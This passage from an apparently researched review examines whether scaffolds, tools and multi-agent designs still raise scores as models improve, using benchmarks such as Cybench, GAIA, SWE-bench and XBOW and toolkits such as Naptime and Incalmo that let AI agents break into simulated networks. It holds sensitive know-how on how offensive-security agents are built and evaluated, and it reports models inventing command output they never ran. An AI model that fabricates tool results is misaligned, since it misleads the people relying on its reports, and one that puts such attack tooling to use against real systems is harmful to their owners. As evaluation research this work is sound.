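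These scaffolds did not rely much on planning or checking. Of the 57 built for GPT-5.4-mini in the full study, all enforced an answer format and 79% prompted the model to reason step by step, but only 12% added a verification pass and 5% took a vote among several answers. About half contained code that solved some questions outright. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to moving unreliable reasoning into code, treating each test differently and enforcing strict formats, rather than to making the model think more. On BigToM, builders found rules that let ordinary code handle much of the task, which helps explain why two quite different models got similar scores.

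### Reasoning prompts on hacking tasks

Cybench (Zhang et al., 2024) compared its standard agent with three alternatives on the two models that had done best. The standard agent wrote five fields at every turn: a reflection on the last result, a plan with its current status, a thought, a log of what it had done, and a command. One alternative kept only the command, another connected the agent to a pseudoterminal so it could use programs that wait for input, and the third gave it web search. Each agent had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks.

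| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved of 40 | GPT-4o, solved of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured format | 7 | 7 |
| Command only | 6 | 5 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

With the reflection, plan, thought and log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task and GPT-4o solved two more. With a single attempt, Claude had solved seven tasks and GPT-4o five, so the stronger model gained less, as the internalisation explanation predicts, but a difference of one task is far too small to support any conclusion.

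The extra fields may have helped the agent remember as well as reason. The agent could see only its last three responses and their results, so the log and plan let it copy forward notes that it would otherwise have forgotten. An agent that can see its complete history needs such notes less, even if its model reasons no better.

When the researchers broke each task into guided subtasks, Claude completed the final step of 11 tasks with the pseudoterminal and 7 without it, while GPT-4o completed 8 with it and 9 without. Zhang's team suggest that a wider range of actions also complicates the agent's job, so a model must use the tool thoughtfully to benefit. If so, some scaffold gains should appear only when a model is good enough to use the scaffold. The counts are again small, and all four versions had a limit of 15 rounds per attempt.

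The joint exercise by government AI institutes included far more attempts. Seah and colleagues ran two open models, which they call E and F, ten times on every task in Cybench and InterCode, then changed one setting at a time. They tried two alternative prompts, one that added instructions to reason and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example.

Neither the reasoning instructions nor the worked example helped. On Cybench, Model E succeeded in 10.5% of attempts with the ordinary prompt, 9.0% with the reasoning instructions and 10.0% with the worked example. Model F went from 8.2% to 7.7% with the worked example. Success rates fell more on InterCode, by up to 5.7 points for Model F and 5.5 for Model E. A statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks found no significant effect from the prompts, and the choice of benchmark mattered most.

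The transcripts suggest that these models were not already doing the reasoning that the prompts asked for. In 28.9% of Model E's ordinary runs and 12.4% of Model F's, the agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. On Cybench, about 81% of Model E's failures ended at the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the limit made almost no difference. An agent in that state needs something that detects when it is stuck. The prompts asked the model to reason, but the exercise did not include a checker that would stop a repeated command and force a change of approach.

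Faults in the test environment could also have hidden gains. An automated scan of the InterCode transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 harder tasks, often together with missing applications. Better prompting can't help an agent that is unable to download the files it needs. The null result is still useful evidence that general advice to think carefully adds little to a cyber score. But the models tested were weak, failing about nine in ten Cybench attempts, so the result can't show that planning advice once helped and stopped helping as models improved.

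### Signs of convergence in software engineering

The longest comparison over time comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent against the strongest agent with an externally developed scaffold. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by "almost 40%". AISI's wording leaves it unclear whether this increase is relative, which would raise a hypothetical score of 40% to about 56%, or in percentage points, which would raise it to about 80%.

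For much of the period, scaffolds mattered more than a new generation of models. The newest model in a simple agent scored lower than the previous generation's best agent. AISI's most recent tests, on models released up to October 2025, showed signs that the gap between simple agents and the best agents was narrowing.

AISI warns against treating this as proof that scaffolds are losing their effect. One alternative explanation is saturation, since the scores of both kinds of agent must converge as they run out of solvable tasks. The other is that specialised scaffolds take time to develop. Anyone can run a new model in a simple loop on the day of its release, but engineers have to study how the model fails before they can build a specialised scaffold for it. If developers release models faster than engineers can adapt scaffolds to them, the best available scaffold will seem to add little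 to the newest model, but may add a good deal a few months later.

The upper line also has a selection effect, because it follows the best of many external scaffolds while the lower line follows one simple design. The gap between them therefore depends partly on how many teams are competing. It measures how far public engineering had moved ahead of a plain agent at each date, not how one scaffold affects successive models.

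Other results suggest that a simple agent can perform well on this kind of work. *Harness Engineering* describes Mini-SWE-Agent, which has about 100 lines of code and one command-line tool. Its developers report that it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The scores come from different models and dates, so they do not isolate the effect of the scaffold.

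The same study cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a scaffold, starting from an agent with only a command line. The resulting agent scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, but not from the system prompt on its own. This fits the idea that models can do without instructions more easily than other parts of a scaffold, though the experiment did not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

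### A failed prediction on GAIA

Starace (2026) directly tested whether scaffolding gains shrink as models improve in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Before collecting the data, he published his hypotheses, including that the most capable models would show smaller differences between scaffolds. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each.

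He compared plain ReAct with two structured scaffolds. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without using tools, then has a fresh copy of the model carry it out. Planner-actor-rater divides the work among three roles, with the rater reviewing progress and asking for revisions. He tested all three scaffolds on five models: Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5.

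The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault interrupted many attempts by the Claude models, so the table gives the Level 2 figures twice, once excluding the interrupted attempts and once counting them as failures.

| Model | Level 1, faulty attempts excluded | Level 2, faulty attempts excluded | Level 2, errors counted as failures |
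|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

At Level 1, the gap between ReAct and planner-actor-rater falls steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, as Starace had predicted. This pattern does not hold at Level 2, where Opus 4.7 had the largest gap in the study, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The statistical analysis confirmed that scaffold effects varied between models, but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the hypothesis.

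The Level 1 pattern supports the prediction less than it appears to, because these figures measure the gap between the worst and best scaffolds, which need not be a gain over the plain agent. Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% at Level 1 with planner-then-executor, clearly below its ReAct score, so much of its gap came from a richer scaffold making a weak model worse. Opus 4.7 did best at that level with ReAct. The penalty for using the wrong scaffold was smaller for Opus than for Haiku, but that doesn't show that the benefit of the right one shrank.

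The gain from planner-actor-rater over ReAct bears more directly on the claim that scaffolding gains shrink. At Level 2, with faulty attempts excluded, this gain rose from 19 points for Haiku to 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. It was only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Starace concludes that model family affected the gain more than capability did.

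Headroom may also explain part of this. Based on the published scores and gaps, GPT-5.5 solved about 76% of Level 2 with ReAct and Gemini about 69%, compared with 56% for Opus. The lower a model's score with ReAct, the more it gained. Headroom can't explain all of the difference, since the best scaffold removed about 64% of Opus's failures but only about a quarter of GPT-5.5's. It is also unclear which model was strongest, because Opus ranked last of the three with ReAct but first with planner-actor-rater once the faulty attempts are excluded.

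The 28-point figure is uncertain because about 18% of Opus's Level 2 attempts with planner-actor-rater did not finish. The fault occurred when a Claude model's request to fetch a web page returned an error that the software couldn't read, and it mainly affected the two structured scaffolds. Treating all the unfinished attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest, which may be too optimistic if the questions that needed more web pages were also harder. Across the whole study, 5,907 of 6,255 planned attempts finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete.

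The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct used a web browser that the agent had to operate page by page, while the structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and tools. For Opus, the odds of success across both levels were about 3.3 times as high with planner-actor-rater as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with planner-then-executor. Those two scaffolds organise the work quite differently but have the same tools, so their similar results could mean that any plan helps, or that searching the web is easier than operating a browser.

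Comparing the two structured scaffolds with each other avoids this problem. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. How a scaffold divides the work may therefore still affect a strong 2026 model's performance, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Planner-then-executor is the simpler design, and using it with Gemini cost less per correct answer than any other combination in the study.

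Some evidence suggests that checking helped. On the harder questions, agents that ran into a tool error went on to answer correctly 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The two designs with planners also made far fewer tool calls, averaging 6 to 9 per attempt compared with 22 for ReAct. Starace suggests that a rater may catch an error, or that a written plan may remain usable after a step fails, but he did not test either idea. The difference in tools could again be responsible, because recovering from a failed search may be easier than recovering from a browser stuck on the wrong page.

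The study's most serious weakness as a test of the internalisation explanation is that every model ran with its reasoning mode off. Starace had planned to leave it on, but pilot runs showed that the cost varied unpredictably between providers. Turning it off for all five models made the comparison fairer in one respect, but it also removed the long chain of thought that is supposed to replace the scaffold's planning and checking. A strong model that cannot reason at length before acting may well benefit from a scaffold that makes it write a plan. The study is good evidence that a more capable model does not automatically gain less from a scaffold, but it does not show whether Opus 4.7 would have needed either of the structured scaffolds with its reasoning on.

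## Custom security tools compared with a plain command line

A purpose-built security tool does part of the model's work, whereas advice to plan or double-check relies on abilities the model already has. The model makes one request, and the tool runs a dozen error-prone commands and returns a short summary instead of pages of raw output. A stronger model should need such tools less because it can run the commands itself.

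### Fewer chances to go wrong

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9^20, or 12%, of its attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. If a tool does five steps per call and never fails, the model only has to get four calls right. The weaker model's success rate then rises to 66% and the stronger model's to 96%. The tool adds more than 50 percentage points for the weaker model and 14 for the stronger.

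On a 200-step task, the pattern reverses. The stronger model succeeds 13% of the time without the tool and 67% with it. The weaker model has practically no chance without the tool and about a 1% chance with it. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents often notice and repair their mistakes. But they show that a tool can stop helping on old tasks and still help a great deal on longer ones, and that a model can be too weak to benefit much.

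### Tools that a model must be good enough to use

Project Naptime, Google's scaffold for exploiting software flaws, is an early example. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, had been working on it since mid-2023 to help automate the search for such flaws. They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a new test suite from Meta that they thought posed its problems in an unrealistically difficult way. Meta gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would make the program fail. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python tool, a debugger and a way to submit answers for automatic checking, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

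The top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allotted to some data. On a second set, called advanced memory corruption, it rose from 24% to 76%. Both comparisons changed several things at once. The original scores allowed one attempt, while the 76% score took twenty. Meta's test also had no loop that let a model think and try again, so the results can't separate the value of such a loop from the value of a debugger.

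On the second set, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's original test, which used a single reply and no agent. Adding software that turns hidden memory errors into visible crashes doubled that to 32%. With Naptime, the model scored 36% in one attempt. With twenty attempts each, the single-reply method scored 42% and Naptime 76%. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the tasks had an unintended easy solution. Without that shortcut, the twenty-attempt scores fell to 32% and 55%, which left Naptime 23 points ahead.

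The table gives the twenty-attempt scores for all four models, using the repaired version of the second set.

| Model | Buffer overflow, single replies | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, single replies | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 21% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 100% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1% | 26% | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 99% | 32% | 58% |

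On buffer overflows, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 80. The two models started from almost the same score, so differences in headroom can't explain the gap. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such an environment fully, since it must chain several tool calls correctly within one attempt. The pattern is less clear on memory corruption, where the small Gemini model gained as much as the large one. With only one attempt, Naptime lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on that set.

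Some of the weaker models' trouble came from the prompt rather than the tools. The buffer-overflow prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, the score of the smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 26% to as much as 72%. That sentence helped Flash more than the whole toolkit had. It could have added almost nothing for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had reached 99% without it.

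An ordinary command-line agent sends a command and waits for it to finish, so it can't easily use a program that stays open and expects further input. *EnIGMA* introduced interfaces that let a model operate a debugger or exchange messages with a server. These interfaces make certain actions possible, whereas a bundling tool only makes them more reliable. The paper covers 390 CTF tasks from four benchmarks and reports that the new interfaces substantially improved the agent's performance. The overall result doesn't show whether weaker or stronger models benefited more.

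Palisade's agent scored higher than EnIGMA's 72% on InterCode-CTF without custom security tools, but harder tasks may offer fewer ways to succeed without them. The EnIGMA researchers also found that models sometimes invent a command's output and continue without having run anything, which they call soliloquizing. Better tools can't help when this happens, because the model doesn't wait for their results.

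### Letting other software do the hacking

Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, takes bundling much further. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025, *Incalmo*) tested it on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must chain many attack steps. The model gives a broad instruction, such as to scan part of the network, and conventional software works out and runs the commands. Other programs record what the agent has discovered and which routes are open to it. The model can look this information up when needed, so it doesn't have to stay in the context window.

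The design came from a study of how agents failed with a plain command line. On the two networks where the best plain agent did best, 47% to 90% of what it tried was irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. More of its work failed because of incorrect commands. On another network, the agent ran 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such clutter makes it hard for a model to keep track of its overall plan.

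According to Anthropic's first summary of the research, models with Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, the only success was a single file that Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted from one network. The counts of five and four appear to pool the results of all six models tested. The later version of Singer and colleagues' paper covers ten models, and each captured at least one critical asset, such as an important database, on six to nine of the ten networks.

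That version also expands the benchmark to 40 networks of 22 to 50 computers. Claude Sonnet 4 had five attempts at each network, and a network counted as a success if any attempt captured at least one critical asset, a form of pass@5. With Incalmo, the model succeeded on 37 networks. With a command line and a prompt that an expert at a leading AI developer helped write, it succeeded on 3. The model was also more reliable with Incalmo, succeeding in all five attempts on 28 networks, compared with none using the command line. Even with Incalmo, it captured every critical asset on only 9 networks.

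The choice of model made little difference. The ten models ranged from small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models with Incalmo beat large models with a command line on nine of the ten networks. Even the strongest agent with only a command line succeeded on just two of the ten, so there is little sign that better models in this generation benefited less from the toolkit.

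Incalmo's software did some of the hacking, but the model still had to decide what to do next. Caldera, an established attack tool that has a library of over 1,000 actions but uses no language model, largely failed on the same ten networks.

Singer and colleagues also tested versions of the toolkit with parts removed or replaced. When they removed the programs that let the model look up facts about the network, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When they kept those programs but replaced the five broad requests with 19 small predefined actions, no model succeeded on any of the ten networks. The small actions mirrored those Incalmo performed to carry out the broad requests, so the models could do roughly the same things in smaller steps. They still did worse than Sonnet 4 had done with a plain command line, so a custom tool that works at the wrong level of detail can evidently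 be worse than none. The reason may be that the models could no longer improvise commands that the designers had left out.

In another experiment, on three networks, the researchers replaced Incalmo's conventional software with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model handled all five kinds of request, the agent failed on every network. When the model handled only one kind, the agent could still succeed on all three, depending on the kind. This would fit a model that can usually do each part of the work but makes errors that accumulate across the parts. However, the copies had only ten interactions per request, and some might have succeeded with more.

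Incalmo's results probably overstate how well the toolkit would work on other networks. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. The simulated networks also had no active defences.

### The same networks without the toolkit

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these ranges without Incalmo because models had become more capable, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The model had a command line on Kali Linux, as Palisade's agent did. On four networks, at least one of the Claude models in the comparison captured a critical asset, but none did on five others.

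Anthropic returned to these results in January 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit that earlier generations needed. According to a companion page from Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks, so it succeeded on at most four. It succeeded in two of five trials on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

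| Model | Scaffold | Networks tried | Networks with at least one critical asset captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain command line | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain command line | 40 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | 40 | 37 |
| Ten models, each counted separately | Incalmo | 10 | 6 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain command line | 9 | At most 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Incalmo | Not run for the system card | – |

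Sonnet 4.5 no longer needs the Incalmo toolkit for some of these networks, and Anthropic's account of the Equifax simulation suggests why. With only a command line, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up before finding the target. With Incalmo, it extracted data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicly known flaw from memory and wrote its own code to exploit it, so training had given it the knowledge that the older model got from Incalmo.

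Models can acquire this kind of knowledge most easily about famous flaws, and the one behind the Equifax breach is old and well documented. The toolkit might keep its value for longer on networks with obscure weaknesses. Some of the progress could also come from training on the benchmark itself. Singer and colleagues published both Incalmo and their test networks, and they warned that developers' future training data might include the benchmark. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened with Sonnet 4.5.

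The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also makes the advance look more sudden than it was. Singer and colleagues report that Sonnet 4, the model just before Sonnet 4.5, had already extracted data from one database in the Equifax simulation without the toolkit. A network counts as a success if the agent captures even one critical asset. Anthropic says in its post that Sonnet 4.5 can extract all the simulated personal data, but the companion page lists "2+" database files for its run, compared with 48 for the older model with Incalmo.

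Incalmo probably still helps Sonnet 4.5, though perhaps less than it helped Sonnet 4. Measuring the effect would require running Sonnet 4.5 with and without the toolkit on the same networks, and the system card reports only runs without it, so the effect can only be guessed roughly. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on at most 44% of the networks. With it, the model would succeed on about 60% if it did only as well as the least successful of the ten earlier models, and on 90% if it matched the most successful.

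Sonnet 4.5 failed on five networks when tested without the Incalmo toolkit. The system card treats this as a sign of a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out attacks mostly on its own, one that significantly reduces the risk of catastrophic harm. But earlier models using Incalmo had collectively captured at least one asset on nine of ten networks. If Anthropic's nine networks come from those ten, as seems likely, weaker models had already captured an asset on at least four of the five where Sonnet 4.5 failed. The failures are therefore good evidence of what the model can do with standard tools, but poor evidence of what an attacker could do by combining it with a toolkit that anyone can download. The attacker would still have to adapt the toolkit to a real target.

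Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* for its successor, Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to that month, but it tests them on two ranges of its own, so its results can't fill the empty row in the table.

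## Specialised penetration-testing systems compared with default coding agents

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Developers of specialised AI systems for this work usually publish one score for the whole system, often using a newer model than earlier systems did, so a higher score could come from the scaffold or the model. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tried to separate the two. They ran ordinary coding agents on a benchmark that two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, had already attempted. They then subtracted the coding agent's score from each specialised system's published score with the closest matching model, and called the difference the architecture residual.

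The XBOW benchmark consists of 104 small web applications covering 26 kinds of weakness. Each application runs in its own container and contains a hidden flag that the agent can recover only by breaking in.

### What the specialised systems add

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system that divides the work among three roles. A coordinator plans the attack and assigns jobs, sandbox agents carry them out, and a validation agent runs each suspected exploit to check that it works. Each sandbox agent has its own context window, so its raw output stays out of the coordinator's context. The sandbox agents share one container, so a file or password that one finds is available to the others.

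PentestGPT V2 is a single agent with more machinery around it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, gave it structured interfaces to 38 security tools, a searchable library of attack techniques, and a database that keeps discovered machines and passwords outside the context window. It also builds an attack tree, whose branches are the routes it has found, suspects or has tried. To decide what to do with a branch, it calculates a difficulty index:

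D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the active branches. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the success rate on the branch so far. The agent attacks when the index is below 0.3, gathers more information when it is above 0.6, and prompts the model to choose when it is in between. If the index is above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons the branch.

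Suppose the agent suspects a weakness because of a program's version number (E = 0.5), expects a route of medium length (H = 0.5), has used 40% of its context (C = 0.4) and has succeeded in half its steps (S = 0.5). The index is 0.48, so the model is left to choose. If several failures then change the values to H = 1, E = 0.3, C = 0.6 and S = 0.1, the index rises to 0.81 and the agent abandons the branch.

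On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password without reconsidering its approach. The new version looked for another way past the login because its index was rising, and it eventually took full control of the machine. On a different machine, the new version correctly identified an undocumented game service that it needed to exploit, but abandoned it after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a hopeless route from an unfamiliar one, so the same rule can save effort on one task and prevent the system from solving another.

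### Three coding agents with the same model

Dhakal's team tested Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and two open-source alternatives, OpenCode and Pi. All three can read files, write scripts and run commands, but have no security planner or attack tree. Each ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on Kali Linux, with a $0.75 limit per task. The researchers put a new random flag in every container, so a memorised flag would score nothing. Each agent made two complete passes through the benchmark. The team then repeated the Codex runs with two prompts that added security instructions.

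| Agent | First pass, of 104 | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |
| Codex, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | $32.81 |
| Codex, whole-system security prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | $32.28 |

Codex averaged 67.3%, OpenCode 53.4% and Pi 50.0%, so the choice of plain agent made a difference of up to 17 percentage points. In the first pass, Codex's lead over each of the other two agents was statistically significant. Codex also cost more than twice as much to run, partly because OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring sooner on many of the tasks they failed. MAPTA's residual would have been about 27 points if Dhakal and colleagues had compared it with Pi.

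Neither security prompt helped. The average fell from 70 tasks to 61 with the detailed prompt and to 64 with the whole-system prompt, and both cost more. But Codex's two unmodified passes had different results on 22 tasks, and the whole-system prompt scored 60 on one pass and 68 on the next. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the prompts did harm. By contrast, the extra sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash in Naptime gave the model a new fact about the task.

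### Calculating the residuals

With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 tasks and failed 24, while plain Codex averaged 70 solved and 34 failed. MAPTA's lead of 10 tasks equals 9.6 percentage points, and it failed 29% fewer tasks than Codex. Its odds of success were 3.3 (80/24), compared with 2.1 (70/34) for Codex, an odds ratio of 1.6.

| System | Model | System's score | Plain Codex | Points | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
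|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 | 29% | 1.6 |
| PentestGPT V2, best of three runs | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 26% | 1.4 |
| PentestGPT V2, mean of three runs | GPT-5.2 | 83% | 79.8% | 3.2 | 16% | 1.2 |

Dhakal and colleagues use the 85.0% figure. With it, the residual is little more than half as many points for the newer model as for the older one, but the share of failures removed is almost the same. However, Deng and colleagues say that 85% was the best of their three trials and the mean was 83%. The Codex figure is also a mean, so 83% is the fairer comparison. With 83%, the residual is clearly smaller for the newer model on all three measures. It also falls below 5 points, the level at which Dhakal's team would call two systems practically comparable.

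The remaining 3.2-point difference could easily be chance. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, judging by how often Codex's results changed between passes and how much PentestGPT V2's varied between trials. Chance is a less likely explanation for MAPTA's lead of 10 tasks, which is about two and a half times its standard error if MAPTA's results vary as much as Codex's.

The two residuals come from different systems, so even a reliable difference between them would not show that a scaffold loses value as models improve. Testing for that would require running one of the systems alongside Codex with both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Dhakal's team ran neither system and relied on the published scores.

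### MAPTA's score came from a single agent

David and Gervais used all three of MAPTA's roles only when testing real open-source applications. For XBOW, they ran the coordinator alone, with a command line and Python, and counted a recovered flag as proof of success. They considered one agent appropriate because the applications were fairly simple. Separate roles and context windows and the validation agent therefore contributed nothing to the 76.9% score on XBOW. Dhakal and colleagues list multi-agent roles among MAPTA's components, but that score came from a single agent that was close to a plain one.

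Other differences between the tests could explain the 9.6 points. MAPTA used GPT-5 in what David and Gervais call high-effort configurations, while Codex used medium effort. In Deng's results, switching on GPT-5.2's thinking mode raised PentestGPT V2's score from 76% to 85%, although that is probably a bigger change than going from medium to high effort. MAPTA also received task descriptions that occasionally hinted at the weakness, and it is unclear whether Codex saw them. Each team made its own repairs to about 40 outdated applications, so the two sets of tasks were not identical.

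The lead also varied by type of vulnerability. MAPTA solved 11 of the 13 tasks on template injection, in which a server runs an attacker's input as part of a page, while Codex averaged 6.5. On cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, MAPTA solved 13 of 23 and Codex averaged 16.5. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the scaffold improves the model's hacking on all types of vulnerability.

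### A weak baseline makes a scaffold look better

Deng and colleagues measured the value of PentestGPT V2's components by adding them one at a time to a basic agent. With GPT-5.2, the basic agent scored 54%. The score rose to 68% with the tool interfaces, 77% once the attack tree and difficulty index were added, and 85% once the memory was added. In this test, the full scaffold added 31 points to the basic agent's score, removed 67% of its failures and multiplied its odds of success by 4.8.

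Codex scored about 80% with the same model. It beat the basic agent by 26 points, about five times the residual that Dhakal and colleagues calculated, although neither agent had any security-specific components. The basic agent had raw command-line access and dropped older material as its context filled up, whereas Codex is a finished product for general programming. Some of the gap may come from differences in the test set-up, since two teams ran the agents. But a good general scaffold apparently provides most of the improvement that PentestGPT V2's components bring to a poor one. A small architecture residual therefore means that security-specific parts add little to a scaffold that already works well, not that scaffolds in general add little.

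Many older specialised systems did worse than the coding agents. Deng's team tested five with GPT-5, and their best scores from three trials ranged from 40% to 49%, lower than the averages of Codex, OpenCode and even Pi. With GPT-5.2, the best of these systems reached 61%, almost 19 points behind Codex. Deng's team used the published code with its default settings, and more tuning might have helped. But these results suggest that the wrong scaffolding can make a model perform worse, as it did when Incalmo's designers replaced its broad requests with 19 small actions.

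Deng and colleagues concluded from the same tests that the benefits of the older designs quickly diminish as models improve. Scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the best system's lead over the worst fell from 12 points to 9. As a share of the worst system's score, the lead fell from 44% to 22.5%, but mostly because that score was higher with GPT-5. The best system failed 16% less often than the worst with GPT-4o and 15% less often with GPT-5, although the odds ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, four of the same systems ranged from 50% to 61%, a spread of 11 points. These results show little sign of scaffolds converging, and a comparison among specialised systems can't show how much any of them adds to a plain agent.

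PentestGPT V2's planning may matter more on longer tasks. According to Deng and colleagues, XBOW tasks typically take one to three steps. They also tested the system on a simulated company network of five machines, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps. The basic agent took over two machines, and adding the tool interfaces made no difference. Adding the attack tree brought the total to three, and adding the memory brought it to four. The samples are tiny, and neither team ran Codex on that network. But the pattern is consistent with a benchmark of short tasks understating what planning and memory can contribute.

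### A newer model in the same scaffold

Changing the model had a much larger effect than the residuals. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 removed about three quarters of the failures and multiplied the odds of success by 5.8. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 also beat PentestGPT V2's best result, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5.

The spending limit per task rose with each newer model, from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $1.50 for GPT-5.2 and $5 for GPT-5.5. The higher limit accounts for only a small part of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2. Prior knowledge of the public benchmark's tasks could also have helped.

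The choice of model can matter just as much inside a specialised system. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tested seven models on 50 CTF tasks using one multi-agent scaffold. Scores ranged from 8% with Llama 4 Maverick to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4, so the scaffold's extra roles evidently couldn't make up for a weak model. Newer or larger models weren't always better, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48%.

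GPT-5.5 fails too few XBOW tasks to show whether specialised scaffolds still help. Running in Codex, it failed eight tasks in each of two passes, including five that it failed both times. A specialised system that removed 26% of these failures, the share calculated from PentestGPT V2's best run, would solve about two more tasks per pass. Six tasks changed result between the two passes, so an experiment of this size couldn't detect such a gain.

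### Costs and second attempts

MAPTA cost $21.38 for the whole benchmark, or $0.27 per solved task. A pass of Codex with GPT-5 cost $27.71, or $0.40 per solved task. Dhakal and colleagues credit MAPTA's design with reducing wasted exploration, although the agent that ran was hardly specialised.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.15 on a successful attempt and $0.51 on a failed one. Dhakal and colleagues state that MAPTA doesn't publish separate costs for successes and failures, but David and Gervais give medians of $0.07 for solved tasks and $0.36 for unsolved ones. They suggest stopping an attempt after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds, since few longer attempts succeed. That would save money but lower the score whenever it stopped an attempt that would have succeeded.

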